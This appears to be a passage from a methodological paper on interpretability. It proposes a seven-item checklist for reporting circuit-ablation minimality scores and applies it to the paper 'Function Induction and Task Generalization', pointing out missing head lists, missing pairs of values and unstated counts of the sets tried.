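A report should first state how F is calculated, what replaces ablated outputs and whether everything outside the circuit is ablated. Gao and Gao's results depended heavily on the replacement. When they used averages from ordinary text, their circuit performed no better than a random set of heads. When they used averages from matching prompts, the two performed differently. An early version of these averages mixed prompts with different label pairs, which shifted results by up to 1 nat.

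For each component, the report should then give:

1. **The set K.** List the actual heads or edges. A description like "all previous heads" also needs the order of removal.
2. **The rule that produced K.** Say whether it was the rest of the class, a search or a special choice, and explain any exceptions.
3. **Both values of F.** Give performance with K ablated and with K and v ablated. Readers can then calculate the score with any denominator.
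4. **The sign of the change.** State whether removing v helped or harmed performance, and whether higher or lower F is better.
5. **The single-removal score.** Give v's score with K empty, measured on the same prompts.
6. **The number of sets tried.** Include sets that gave low scores and any tried by hand before the final analysis.
7. **Uncertainty on fresh data.** Choose K on one batch of prompts, measure the score on another and give an interval.

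Gao and Gao follow the last recommendation for their groups of heads. They choose each group using one batch of prompts, test it on another and calculate intervals from 4,000 bootstrap resamples. Researchers who don't run a minimality test should say so, as *Criterion C4* recommends and as the jet-tagger study and Gao and Gao do.

Here is the checklist applied to *Function Induction and Task Generalization*:

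| Item | What the paper gives |
|---|---|
| Set K | No list in the paper, though the released code may contain it |
| Rule | "Manually constructed" |
| Both values of F | 0.56 for the intact circuit, but no pair of values for each head |
| Sign | The formula uses the absolute change |
| Single-removal score | No score from the circuit alone; path patching measures a different effect |
| Number of sets tried | Not stated |
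| Uncertainty on fresh data | No separate batch described for the final scores |

The result is still some evidence that the heads matter, particularly because path patching had already picked them out. But a reader can't tell which heads needed a special K or how many attempts it took to find one. Sampling error could also matter for the weakest heads. If a head's effect had a standard deviation of 1 logit across the 100 prompts, the standard error would be 0.1, and a score of 0.17 would be less than two standard errors from zero.

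Most of the gaps could be filled by testing all 18 heads with K empty, and again with the rest of each head's group as K. This would take only 40 measurements of F and would supply the first five items. Any head that scores low in both tests could then have a separate search.
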